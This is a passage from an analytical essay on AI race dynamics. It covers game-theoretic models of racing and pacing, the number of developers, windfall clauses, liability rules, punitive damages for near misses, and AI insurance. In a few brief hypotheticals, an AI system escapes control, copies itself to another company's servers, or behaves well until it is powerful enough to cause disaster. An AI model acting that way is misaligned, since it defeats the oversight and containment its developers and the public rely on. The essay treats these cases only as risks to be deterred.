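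This model also shows more precisely when Tan's cancellation applies. Risk depends only on the more capable firm, so if two firms are equally capable and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the risk by slowing down. A leading firm can reduce it, at least until its rival overtakes it or crosses the threshold. That is why a high enough hazard rules out racing in this model, although a bigger disaster never deters Tan's players.

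Firms don't always reach the threshold even when pacing is an equilibrium. If they are already far above it, they would lose growth for a long time while waiting for safety work to catch up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime, so the leader may prefer to keep racing. In the model, the only cost of a disaster is the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that gave any weight to the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

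Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that races in secret keeps its lead even after its rival notices and starts racing too. Suppose each firm sees only what the other has deployed, and deployment comes a fixed time after development. If we put the earlier numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 6% a year only if this delay is at most about a year. At 8%, the delay can be up to about three years, and above 15% it can be any length. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for real companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, could shorten the delay.

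### When the two sides disagree about the risk

So far both sides have agreed on how likely a disaster is, but in reality each acts on its own estimate, and one sufficiently optimistic side is enough to start the race. Suppose W is 10 and D is 90, and one government puts the risk at 20% while the other puts it at 5%. The second gains by building regardless of what the first does. The first would hold back if it could trust the second to do the same, but it knows the second will build, so it builds too.

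Each side also needs to doubt its *own* system. Suppose both governments think a superintelligence built by their rival would have a 20% chance of escaping control, but their own only an 8% chance. Both would call the race dangerous, but either would expect to gain 2 by building while the other held back. They are in a prisoner's dilemma by their own estimates, even if the true risk is 20% for both.

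Tan calls a related effect the saviour premium. A player who thinks its system is safer than its rival's expects deploying first to reduce the chance of disaster, and this benefit grows with D, the harm a disaster would do. If D is 90 and the difference in safety is ten percentage points, the premium is 9, which exceeds the deployment cost of 8 in the earlier example. Fear of disaster would therefore lead this player to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

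Ikaxas argues that most of the people who would make the decision take the danger seriously enough to make the race a stag hunt. Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the risk is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably "non-negligible". Only two of the four have given a figure, and 10% reaches the crossover only if a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A leader's estimate of the overall risk may also differ from their estimate of the risk from their own company. There is even less evidence about governments. Ikaxas mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control, but admits that it is hard for an outsider to interpret.

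### Checking on a rival

Ikaxas thinks that once both sides see the game as a stag hunt, an agreement strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and the hard part is "verification and assurance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that this is possible. He wrote in 2024 that a country could too easily break out of an agreement and race to superintelligence, citing both the incentive to do so and the fear that others would act on it. The incentive alone would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt cooperation fails because of the fear, which good inspections could reduce.

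The effect of monitoring may depend on when in the race it happens. Tan expects it to help early on, when a leader that can confirm its rival is years from deploying anything can stop worrying about being preempted and do more safety work. Near the end, monitoring may show a laggard that its rival is about to succeed, and the laggard may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is less of a disaster.

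This limits what transparency can do, but only if the laggard has something dangerous to deploy and expects to lose nearly everything if it doesn't deploy it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a follower that sees the leader waiting can catch up. Their result favours openness as long as there is still time to respond, which is no longer the case in the situation Tan warns about.

### Players who badly want to win

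The crossover W/(W + D) also depends on how each side values winning. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* objected that W could be larger than D. A disaster kills everyone, but a winner might get to use the resources of the reachable universe for whatever it values. If W were ten times D, building would be worthwhile at any risk below 91%.

The commenter first dismissed this as utilitarian arithmetic that real leaders don't do, but then thought of a more selfish version, in which a leader who expects to die of old age might live almost indefinitely if superintelligence arrives soon enough. Ikaxas replied that government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account, although the heads of AI companies might well be.

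Players can also overestimate the value of winning. *Against racing to AGI*, which Leonard Dung co-wrote, argues that the usual case for racing understates the risks, overstates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If that is right, some players have overvalued W, and persuading them of this would lower the crossover without a treaty.

Evidence of danger would have to persuade the governments least willing to pause. Suppose the true risk is 20% and both sides know it. A government that thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good would join a pause. If its rival thinks a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the rival will keep building unless the risk exceeds 50%, and the first government's best reply is to build as well. More evidence of danger might eventually persuade the rival to pause, and so might a smaller prize for winning.

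## How the number of developers and the size of the prize change the result

Most of the games about mutual restraint have two players and a prize of fixed size, but economists have also built models in which the number of players and the size of the prize can vary. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

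Their abstract also describes a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that these firms still race because a disaster would hit them whether or not they had taken part, and taking part at least gives them a chance of winning.

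Tan's players deploy at an expected loss for the same reason. But here, whether firms are in that position depends on how many there are, so a merger or a limit on entry could get them out of it. The result is also weaker than the no-choice claim, because dropping out doesn't ruin a firm. The firm gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the danger from the others.

### Why extra resources can help or harm

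Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. The Harris School of Public Policy says extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Neither the abstract nor the summary explains the reversal, but a simplified version of the model with hypothetical numbers suggests a reason.

Suppose that the winner of a safe race gets 10 and the other firms get nothing, while a disaster costs every firm 10. A firm's risk of causing a disaster equals the share of its resources that it spends on speed. Firms discount the future by 10% a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI. In equilibrium, the results are:

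| Number of firms | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives | Risk of disaster | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −1.2 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

The critical number of firms is three. With two, AGI is worth having on average, so each firm hurries partly to beat its rival and partly to get the benefits sooner. If the firms had ten times the resources, AGI would arrive soon anyway, so impatience would matter less and they could devote a larger share of their resources to safety.

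With five firms, AGI is a bad prospect on average, so each firm has some reason to delay it and spends less on speed. If all five have ten times the resources, none can delay AGI for long, so they have less reason to hold back. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it when there are only two firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment devices can help. If one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly, they should slow down too, because a slower rival is less likely to finish first and less likely to cause a disaster if it does.

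If one firm commits to spending less on speed, its rival may cut back only slightly. In the example with two firms, if one commits to spending only 10% on speed, the other cuts its share from 23.9% to 22.9%, and the committed firm loses more than half of its expected payoff. A commitment to 22% would leave both firms slightly better off. So a firm that cares only about its own payoff might make a modest commitment, but it wouldn't make a drastic one without a matching promise from its rival.

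### What a month's delay costs a racing lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the difference between labs racing and labs keeping to an agreed pace. It covers a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research continues as capabilities advance, so a slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

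Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before a lab accepts it. The answer for a racing lab is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. The prize share π is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and the labs share the rest equally.

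In the main example there are three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 50%. The calculation for one lab goes like this:

1. Arriving a month later costs the lab 0.25% through discounting.
2. The delay also lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Since the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps in any case, this costs about 2.5% of what the lab expects to get.
3. If all three labs waited a month, they would get the full reduction in hazard. One lab waiting alone gets only a third of it.
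4. The full reduction therefore has to be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three labs wait together. Nobody loses ground to a rival, and the industry gets the full reduction, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by only 0.25%. (A reduction of 1% here means 0.01 of cumulative hazard, which improves the odds of survival by a factor of about 1.01.)

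Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%. The externality adds another 0.5 points, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
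| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Safety research always gets at least 5% of the computing power, and with four labs in the race, each already puts all the rest into capability research. On these numbers, going from five labs to four would therefore not reduce the risk, but going from three to two would reduce it about as much as a rule that delayed three labs by a year.

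When N = 1, only r is left in the formula, and a single lab would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. We can't use this result to predict the effect of a merger, because Gan gives each lab the same computing power however many labs there are. A merged lab would have the chips of both its predecessors and might go faster.

The table also assumes that adding a lab increases the total hazard only if it changes the pace. Gan also tries assuming that every lab adds its own fixed source of hazard. The reduction that a lab demands for a month's delay then rises from 0.75% for a lone lab to 7.5% with two labs and 8.3% with three, and falls back to 7.5% with five. Up to three labs, the total risk therefore rises partly because rivalry makes each lab race harder. With more than three, each lab may race less hard, but the total risk still rises because there are more places where something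 can go wrong.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

In the three-lab example, a common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Gan attributes 91% of this reduction to ending the contest, because the risk would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize went to a random lab regardless of who arrived first.

The answer changes if labs first have to count all the hazard from their own research while the contest continues. This alone lowers the risk to 33%, and ending the contest afterwards achieves only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest achieves 65% of the reduction. Neither order is correct, because the two causes multiply each other's effects, so a lab that ignores two-thirds of its own hazard responds three times as strongly to the prize.

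These figures also depend heavily on the model's starting point. The 75% is an input from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which also supplied the number of labs. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and chooses κ to produce that speed. The contest must account for whatever the other two forces don't, so its large share of the 8.3% results mostly from the assumed speed and doesn't measure how competitive the labs are.

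With a starting risk of 25%, a racing lab accepts a month's delay for a 1.7% reduction in hazard, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below a starting risk of about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, because discounting and the externality alone would make labs go even faster. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe. The model concerns a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but someone who applied those estimates to it would have little reason to attribute the labs' speed to the contest.

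The more robust result is that a common rule is much safer than racing. The risk is 6% under a common rule and 75% under racing in one case, and 4% and 25% in the other. But the model assumes that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

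Labs could also reach the slow pace without a limit on research if they all published every capability finding immediately. Each lab's research would then speed up all of them equally, which would remove both the contest and the externality. Gan shows that each lab would weigh the whole hazard from its research against the whole benefit, as it would under a common rule.

In practice, publication falls short of full and immediate sharing. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to put more effort into that research. Foreign labs can also read what is published. Publishing findings is very different from letting inspectors see how much computing power goes to safety, because inspection leaves every lab's lead intact.

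One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule that binds every lab. If one of three labs slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

If one lab slows slightly, its rivals might even speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason for caution. But its chance of winning can also become more sensitive to extra speed, which encourages it to go faster. In Gan's formula, where N is the number of labs, the reason for caution is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps in any case. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times. Bueno de Mesquita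 and colleagues' optimistic result about commitments to go slowly may therefore be least reliable when there are many competitors.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Each lab still gains as much from getting ahead as before, so the accord doesn't slow the race.

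Audits could reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. In an extreme case, every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. Racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But labs race faster in response, so the risk falls to 66% instead. Across the cases Gan tries, this risk compensation, which also occurs in the SPT model, cancels only 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

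Audits could still slow a lab down directly if an auditor found a fault and a board then delayed the release, but the model doesn't include these steps. Under a voluntary accord, the lab would also have a reason to overrule the auditor when a rival is close behind. Gan doesn't address how well the audits work and claims only that they leave the incentive to speed up in place.

### Giving away the prize

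Governments and companies could also make winning less valuable without changing the number of labs. Under a windfall clause, for example, every developer promises to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. This reduces what the winner keeps and gives the losers less reason to regret losing.

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the 2013 race model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d be how bad a team considers the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If there is no disaster, the payoffs are:

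Winner: 1 − τd

Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

Here e is the enmity between the teams. The gap between winning and losing is (1 − τ)e. As a share of what the winner gets, it is:

(1 − τ)e / (1 − τd)

This is the teams' new effective enmity, and they choose the same safety levels as they would if their original enmity had this value. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster without a pledge is 67%. If they pledge half of the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to about 0.56 and the risk to 45%. If they pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero and both teams choose full safety.

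The teams also gain from this. Before they know who is ahead, each expects a payoff of about 0.17 without the clause and 0.8 if they pledge the whole prize, because a prize that someone else spends is better than a disaster. They would agree to give everything away as long as d was below about 0.83. With five teams the limit rises to about 0.97, since each team then has less to lose. (The same calculation makes a dangerous race look like a good opportunity for a clause, but Bova and colleagues advise against making a race more dangerous to encourage firms to join.)

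A smaller prize also slows the labs in Gan's model. If the winner gave away two-thirds of the prize and no lab valued the donation, π would fall from 50% to 25% and the risk from 75% to 49%.

For the clause to work, firms must want to join and must believe that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives anything up alone. But a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway gains nothing from signing. For leaders with a smaller lead, learning who is ahead often strengthens the incentive to join, which suggests that those who signed early would not want to withdraw.

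Once a firm has won, however, it would be better off keeping the money than sharing it as promised, and with the most powerful technology in the world, it might be able to obstruct the courts. The promise also has to cover what the developers want. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide and transfer the prize, which is reasonable for profits but much less so for military advantage or the power to decide how others use AI.

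### When a rival's release is worth waiting for

Competition can also make firms wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can either release a system immediately or test it privately and decide later. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm can withdraw it before it does further harm.

When two firms compete, the one that releases first gains a larger share of the market, which gives both a reason to rush. But if their systems are similar, a firm can also wait for its rival to release and learn from the result. When private tests are imprecise, both firms may wait, even though they would earn more in total if both released at once.

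As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the two firms in this model go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When the risk is high enough, neither would release early even if they coordinated. A larger first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely. Greater similarity between the systems has the same effect, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and being first then wins more customers.

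This is a useful correction to the view that competition always speeds up deployment, but it applies only to accidents that people can survive and learn from. No developer would survive to learn from a rival's superintelligence killing everyone, so for that kind of disaster the benefit of waiting mostly disappears, while the first-mover advantage remains.

### Can anyone change the number?

Few companies can compete at the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) put the number in the United States at five to ten firms and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That cost keeps most newcomers out even without government intervention.

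Early leaders may become harder to catch. Choi and colleagues point out that users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, that a lab with better internal models can build the next one faster, and that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. These barriers would reduce the number of competitors over time. But they also make an early lead more valuable, so a race to become one of the last few companies could be particularly intense.

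Open-weight models lower these barriers because anyone with enough hardware can download and run them, and a company can adapt one instead of paying to train its own from scratch. They give customers a cheap alternative, which shrinks the leader's prize, but they also increase the number of organisations that can deploy a dangerous system. Which effect matters more depends on whether followers mainly copy what already exists or create new dangers. A government can block or allow mergers between domestic companies, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

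Foreign rivals limit what a merger or a national rule can achieve. A rule that binds every American lab but no Chinese one falls between restraint by a single lab and a rule that binds every lab, so a calculation that assumes every lab complies would overstate its effect. The AI Futures Project considers domestic pacing quite valuable despite the threat from China, and recommends moving to international pacing as early as feasible.

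Governments can influence the number of developers through merger law, subsidies and access to chips, which casts doubt on the claim that the structure of the race is fixed. But the number is not easy to control, and if Gan is right that the race is already at its limit with four labs, governments would need to remove several large competitors before the risk fell much.

### Fewer developers, more power

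Even if mergers between developers reduced the risk of an accident, they would give the remaining developers more power. A company that alone controlled AI capable of doing most human work could dominate the economy and might be able to ignore elections and courts. Weaker forms of the problem would come much sooner, because a company without serious rivals can raise its prices, and its customers have no good alternative if its products are unsafe.

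Having fewer developers also creates a safety problem that the race models leave out. Choi and colleagues note that if hospitals and banks all depend on a few systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many of these institutions at once. Mergers reduce the number of companies that could make a mistake, but if only one company remains, its mistake could affect everyone.

The objection applies most strongly to Dziuda's recommendation, in the Harris School of Public Policy's summary, to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Existing companies would ask for the same policy if they only wanted to protect themselves. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may sincerely want industry-wide rules, since common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that wanted to keep out newcomers might make the same request, so we can infer little about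 a company's motives from it.

A common rule on the pace of research avoids some of these problems because no lab has to leave the market, but it is still an agreement among competitors. The rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes harm to anyone else and what customers lose by waiting almost six years for better AI. Gan suggests that competition authorities treat agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A rule that slows every lab in the same proportion also keeps today's leader ahead.

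A public AI project would add a developer instead of removing one. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that a government project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Such a project wouldn't protect existing companies from competition, but it would give the technology to a government, which already has an army and a police force. It would also have to stay slow even when a private or foreign rival was about to overtake it. If the government wouldn't accept that, the project would become another competitor in the race.

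## Liability and insurance

Courts and insurers can make winning the race with an unsafe system less valuable, without reducing the number of developers or getting them to agree on a pace. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, describe liability as one of the forces that normally give companies a financial incentive to develop responsibly. The others are regulation and the market, since customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. They think, as Carlsmith does, that these forces probably explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety.

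The same forces appear to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, just as passengers can't inspect aviation software, and the AI company may misjudge the model too. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. For example, a biased tool for deciding whom to release before trial harms the accused, not the court that bought it. It is hard to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and future generations can't sue. AI companies can also move to another country fairly easily, which makes them harder to regulate.

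Even a company that is certain to finish first will invest in safety only as far as liability and insurance make it worthwhile. A rival makes speed more valuable, so liability then has to outweigh the head start a company gains by neglecting safety.

### How much liability makes waiting rational

In Tan's model of two players racing to deploy AGI, a bigger disaster deters neither of them, because each suffers it whether it leads or follows. Liability is different because only the leader pays it. As before, V is the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is aligned and D the cost of a disaster to each player. If the leader also pays a liability of L when the system is misaligned, its payoff in a winner-takes-all race becomes:

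πV − (1 − π)(D + L) − I

The follower's payoff is still −(1 − π)D.

Tan derives the necessary liability as follows:

1. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of leading, πV − (1 − π)L − I. D cancels out as before, but L doesn't.
2. A player therefore deploys only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)L)/π.
3. A planner who cared about both players would count D twice, and would deploy only if V were greater than (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.
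4. The two conditions are the same when L = 2D.

Suppose again that π is 80%, I is 8 and D is 90.

| Liability if the system is misaligned (L) | Smallest prize for which a player deploys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 90 | 32.5 |
| 180 | 55 |

If the prize is 20, any liability above 40 makes waiting the better choice. A liability of 180, or 2D, is needed to prevent every deployment that would give the two players a combined expected loss.

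Usually, a firm needs to pay only for the harm it does to others, because it already accounts for its own losses. Tan's leader has to pay for its own loss as well, because it would suffer the same loss if it waited and its rival deployed. By the same reasoning, five players would require a liability of 5D, and harm to people outside the race would raise the figure further. Both players must also face the liability, because if only one does, the other still deploys for any prize above 10.

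Tan proposes enforcing liability through money that developers put up before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, rather than through ordinary lawsuits. A developer would lose the money if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. This would be a stronger deterrent than the formula suggests. With a prize of 20, a certain loss of 8 deters a player as much as a 20% chance of losing 40. But the scheme requires a certifier who can tell whether a system is safe. Tan admits that nobody could put up 2D if D is the cost of global ruin, and that a player might consider the lost money a fair price for total dominance. He therefore treats the threshold as a guide to the direction policy should take, and expects it to be most useful for survivable disasters.

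### Negligence, strict liability and firms that can't pay

Courts ordinarily award damages after the harm has happened. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under either rule, it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets wouldn't cover the damages it might owe.

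A firm with $100 billion in assets might have a new system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The firm could pay for at most a tenth of that harm. Another month of testing would halve the risk, which would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected payout by at most $500 million. Because the firm would also lose $800 million in sales to a rival, liability alone may not persuade it to keep testing.

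| Legal rule | Expected damages without the test | Expected damages with the test | Saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the firm could pay in full | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Strict liability, with assets of $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Negligence, if the court thinks a careful firm would test | $1 billion | 0 | $1 billion |
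| Negligence, if the court doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is worthwhile for society, but under strict liability the firm skips it. It would test if it had no rival and the delay cost it only $200 million. A negligence rule works better here because the firm avoids all liability by testing. The outcome then depends on what the court considers reasonable.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that courts in practice tend to compare a firm's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If every developer skips a safety test, skipping it may look reasonable. A race can therefore lower the legal standard along with the level of safety, which is a good reason to prefer strict liability where firms can pay. Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working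 radios, although most of the industry had not fitted them. But a judge can more easily see that a tugboat needs a radio than decide which tests a new kind of AI system needs.

How many AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout considers damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much, several start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more money. OpenAI's valuation was then $300 billion, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion. But a high valuation doesn't mean a company has the cash to pay damages, and investors might be less willing to fund a company that had just caused a disaster. Even a company that could pay $20 billion would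 still be judgment-proof if it caused $1 trillion of harm.

Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because both men seem to believe that whoever wins the race will decide the fate of humanity. This is a guess about two people, but it matches Tan's worry that a large enough prize makes any affordable penalty worth paying.

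### Damages for near misses

A large enough catastrophe could leave the company responsible unable to pay damages, and after human extinction no one could sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore argues that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. He also wants developers to carry liability insurance so that they can pay larger awards.

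Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, for which no court could collect damages. The expected harm is $10 billion. The same fault also has a 50% chance of causing a near miss, in which the system copies itself to another company's servers, does $50 million of damage and is then shut down. If the court awards $20 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer's expected payment is $10 billion, which equals the expected harm. But if a near miss is only 5% likely, the award has to be $200 billion, twice the amount that would bankrupt the firm in the previous example. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that usually cause smaller accidents first.

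Weil's rule would also make the developer responsible for a near miss pay for it directly. In Tan's model, by contrast, such a "warning shot" only persuades the players that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, which doesn't slow them down and may even speed up a player who trusts its own system more than its rival's. Tan thinks a warning shot can help only if it is severe enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize.

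Punitive damages for near misses have several problems. The court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 400 times the compensation. A legislature could change the rule about malice and recklessness much more easily than the constitutional limit. A company that would owe $20 billion for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. And if the AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a disaster, there may be no near miss to punish.

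Even when the harm is small enough to pay for, the victim has to show who caused it. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the copying, while the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the goals an agent pursued, how well it could predict the results and what safeguards it had, and use these as evidence about the people who built and used it. Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But if agents from several companies took part in a cyberattack, the victim might still struggle to show whose agent did the damage.

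The argument for using liability to reduce extinction risk is that precautions against survivable accidents often prevent worse ones too. Tan argues that a developer can't tell in advance which kind of disaster a misaligned system would cause, so a penalty for deploying one deters both. This is plausible for some precautions, such as better containment, which makes it harder for an agent to escape from a test whatever it would do next. But liability gives developers most reason to fix the faults that are likely to end up in court. A developer could reduce its legal bills by training a system to stop making visible mistakes, without learning how it would behave if it had the chance to take control.

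### What the courts can do now

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is still going ahead and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. If the technology's complexity makes a case excessively difficult for the victim to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

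The directive considerably improves the position of someone whose medical software gives a dangerous answer, but it does less about catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim under it, so if an AI agent wrecks a company's servers, the company has to rely on other law. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence might well cover a misaligned system that passes every known test.

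In the United States, people have mostly sued AI developers under ordinary injury and copyright law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the developer of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the design claims, but didn't decide whether it was defective. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claim that it had copied their books from pirate libraries. Developers can therefore face serious claims and large bills, but neither case is about a developer losing control of a system.

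### Insurers as regulators

Insurance might seem likely to make things worse, because a firm that doesn't pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer now has a reason to prevent them, and several ways to do so:

- It can charge careful customers less. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find.
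- It can refuse to cover certain risks, or leave the customer to pay part of every loss.
- It can require safeguards. Insurers that cover cyberattacks often insist that customers use more than a password to log in, and an AI insurer could insist on protection against malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages.
- It can pay for research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

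According to Trout, these efforts are most likely to outweigh the moral hazard when an insurer covers a few large customers for large sums, specialises in their industry and has to set prices without waiting to learn from accidents. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance, but says the company didn't fund the research.) Clear and strict liability also helps, because otherwise it can be cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent harm. Some insurers have helped customers to hide damaging information or to take steps that only look like risk management.

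Insurance could be particularly useful in a race because an insurer that covers every developer has no reason to care which of them wins. It can, for example, require a month of testing from all of them, so that none falls behind. This advantage disappears if insurers compete with one another, because the competition premise can then apply to them as well as to developers. In a new market, an insurer may charge too little to win customers and collect data, and a developer that dislikes one insurer's conditions can go to another.

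For this reason, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers and modelled on the one in American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, and a mutual that insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

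Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but insurance was not the only reason it worked. Before the accident, American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operators and a 1975 law already made them share the cost of any major accident, yet they did not police one another. The government could also take away a plant's licence. The example is better evidence for insurance backed by a strong regulator after a frightening accident than for insurance alone.

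Insurers also struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Trout finds that they handle uncertain risks fairly well once they know what to look for, as with nuclear accidents, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic took them by surprise. For AI, insurers might have to base premiums on crude measures such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums wouldn't fall if a company spent an extra month on testing, although they might lead it to deploy a system less widely.

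### Who would buy the cover?

When Trout wrote in December 2025, insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the harm that AI had caused so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Insurers were starting to change this, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and established companies such as Munich Re and Chubb were offering policies specifically for AI. Some developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, also promised to defend business customers against copyright claims.

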